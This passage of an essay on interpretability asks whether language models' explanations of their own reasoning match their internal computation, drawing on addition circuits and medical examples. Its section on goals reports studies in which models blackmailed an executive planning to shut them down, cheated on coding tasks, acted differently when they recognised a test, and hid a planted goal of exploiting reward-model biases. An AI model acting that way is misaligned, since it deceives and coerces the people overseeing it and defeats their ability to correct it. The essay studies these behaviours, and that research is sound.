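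Training can improve self-description. In *Introspective Coupling* (2026), models learned from a fixed set of explanations while their behaviour changed, and the explanations they gave came to match their new behaviour better than the training explanations did. But a model could learn how it behaves, such as that it gets most two-digit sums right, without learning anything about the number circles it uses to calculate them. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) addresses the harder problem of teaching models to describe their internal mechanisms, and examines whether a model can learn to describe its own mechanisms better than another model can.

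The experiments above show that some self-reports depend on internal activity. They don't show whether a newer model would describe its addition more accurately than Haiku did, because none of them compared a newer model's explanation of how it added two numbers with a traced circuit.

### When the working is on the page

Haiku explained its answer after giving it, so the explanation could not have helped produce the 95. Steps that a model writes before its answer can help, because every later token can draw on them through attention. Once the model has written "6 + 9 = 15, carry 1", it can use the written carry when it adds the tens.

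*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) sorted 5,598 fragments of language models' written working from 101 addition problems with four or six digits. In some of them, the model explicitly adds a carry from an earlier column. To find out whether a model relies on the carry it writes, a researcher could change that carry from 1 to 0 and see whether the next digit falls by 1.

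The steps a model writes down do not always match its computation. When Anthropic researchers had Claude calculate the square root of 0.64, its internal features included the intermediate step it had written down, the square root of 64. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, its written steps described a calculation that the researchers found no trace of. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and wrote steps that would lead to that answer.

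Even when a model shows its working accurately, the smallest steps remain unexplained. A model that writes "6 + 9 = 15" and uses the result may have obtained the 15 from a lookup-table feature or by representing the numbers as points on a circle. The written steps accurately describe the column method but don't show how the model added the digits in each column.

### From sums to judgement

Many uses of language models call for judgement, and experts may disagree about the right answer. Lindsey and colleagues examined several medical examples, including one in which a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant had high blood pressure, a headache and abdominal pain. When prompted for one other symptom to ask about, Haiku suggested visual disturbances.

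The features for her condition activated features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that did not appear in the question. These then activated features for other symptoms of preeclampsia. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, Haiku suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits a rival diagnosis of a bile duct or gallbladder disorder. In this case, Haiku reached a sensible answer through steps that a doctor would recognise.

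In a less clear example, a 45-year-old man had fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, and Haiku suggested asking about chest pain. It gave the plausible explanation that chest pain could point to an acute heart condition. But the features for that condition received only weak input from the features for his symptoms, and the researchers could not tell whether Haiku had compared the likely diagnoses. This suggestion and the earlier one were both reasonable, and only the internal evidence showed a difference in how well each case supported them.

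Matthieu Queloz and Pierre Beckmann argue in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) that a doctor cannot rely only on a model's test results, because a model that scores 95% may still use shortcuts that fail on an unusual patient. We reasonably expect a person who explains a subject well to be good at related tasks. Queloz and Beckmann warn against making the same inference about language models, whose answers come from many parallel mechanisms of uneven quality. One of their examples is Haiku's two paths for 36 + 59.

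They also use addition as an example of computation that deserves trust. The circuits in Nanda and colleagues' small network and in Llama-3.1-8B follow the structure of addition closely enough to work on new sums. So the same research supports both a warning about human-like output and the claim that people can interpret unfamiliar computation. Goodfire stresses the second point in its defence of Llama's circles.

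Queloz and Beckmann also require that the circuit be in use and control the output. Llama's date errors show why this matters, since the model can compute a sum correctly and still give the wrong month.

### Goals and values

In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument about motives, though they don't base it on arithmetic. An AI that wants to help and an AI with stranger drives could both be helpful in ordinary situations, so Yudkowsky and Soares look for differences in unusual ones. Their examples include models that blackmailed people in tests, cheated on coding tasks, or encouraged users' delusions despite being able to explain why that was harmful.

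Unlike algorithms, which can differ yet give the same output on every possible input, goals would hardly count as different if they never led to different behaviour. Behaviour can therefore reveal a model's goal in principle, provided the tests include situations where the possible goals conflict. In practice, nobody can test every situation, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test.

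The addition cases support only part of the argument about goals. They show that training can produce correct output through a mechanism nobody expected, but not that such a mechanism will behave badly in new situations. The Clock correctly computes sums that were not in its training data, whereas a network that had memorised its training examples would fail on them. Yudkowsky and Soares list misbehaviour that is more relevant, but it could come from inconsistent habits, role-play or stable alien drives, and they acknowledge that the cause is a matter for speculation.

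A test in Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives more direct evidence that good behaviour can depend on hidden conditions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The unmodified model never resorted to blackmail, but "fake" and "fictional" appeared in its J-space while it was still reading the emails. When the researchers suppressed these and similar representations, the model sometimes threatened blackmail.

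The result suggests that the model behaved well partly because it recognised the situation as staged. The suppression could have affected its behaviour in other ways, so the experiment does not show how it would act in a real situation that it recognised as real.

Self-reports about goals can also be unreliable. In an earlier experiment, researchers trained a version of Claude to exploit biases in the models that score its answers. The model was reluctant to reveal this goal when asked, but the goal was detectable in its internal features. Because the researchers planted the goal, the experiment shows that a model can have a hidden goal, but not how often ordinary training produces one.

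*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) trained models to make choices according to particular preferences and asked about those preferences in a separate conversation. The models became able to describe their preferences accurately without explicit training in self-description, but only much later in training than they began acting on them. This case is closer to Haiku's addition than the planted goal is, because nothing in the training encouraged concealment.

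### How far the arithmetic cases generalise

Waves suit addition because addition is unusually symmetric. Medical judgement and moral values have no comparable structure, so there is little reason to expect number circles or anything like the Clock in those areas. But even without waves, correct answers can't show which method a network uses if more than one could produce them. The symmetry matters more to whether researchers can interpret unfamiliar computation, because it gave them a precise pattern to look for.

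The models' age and size are also legitimate concerns, since GPT-J is old, Haiku dates from October 2024, and the modular networks are tiny. The line-length experiment shows that a newer Claude model can still use a quantity missing from its reportable J-space, so this kind of gap is not confined to old models. The experiment does not show whether newer models add in the same way.

Larger models are also harder to interpret. *The Story So Far*, an overview of interpretability on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says that methods that succeeded on artificially simple networks failed on real language models in 2024 and 2025, and that different teams mapped the same model differently. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that the field is between 1/50 and 1/5,000 of the way to what the largest problems require. Success in explaining how a model does arithmetic does not imply similar success in explaining its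 values.

The accounts of language models are also incomplete, so the models may use more familiar methods too. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) tested a transformer that extracts a chosen digit from the result of a calculation, and found that quantities from the standard solution could be readable inside the network even when they were not steps in producing the answer. Queloz and Beckmann also cite a study of GPT-2 in which 20 searches for a circuit that could do a task found several with little overlap. Finding one sufficient circuit therefore does not rule out others.

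The same uncertainty applies to Haiku. When it names the capital of the state containing Dallas, one path goes through Texas and another goes directly from Dallas to Austin. Its addition could also use more than one path, with a carrying step in the part of the computation that the researchers could not interpret. Even then, Haiku's explanation would be introspection only if it depended on that step. Researchers could test this by changing how Haiku calculates the sum, without changing the answer, and checking whether its explanation changes too.
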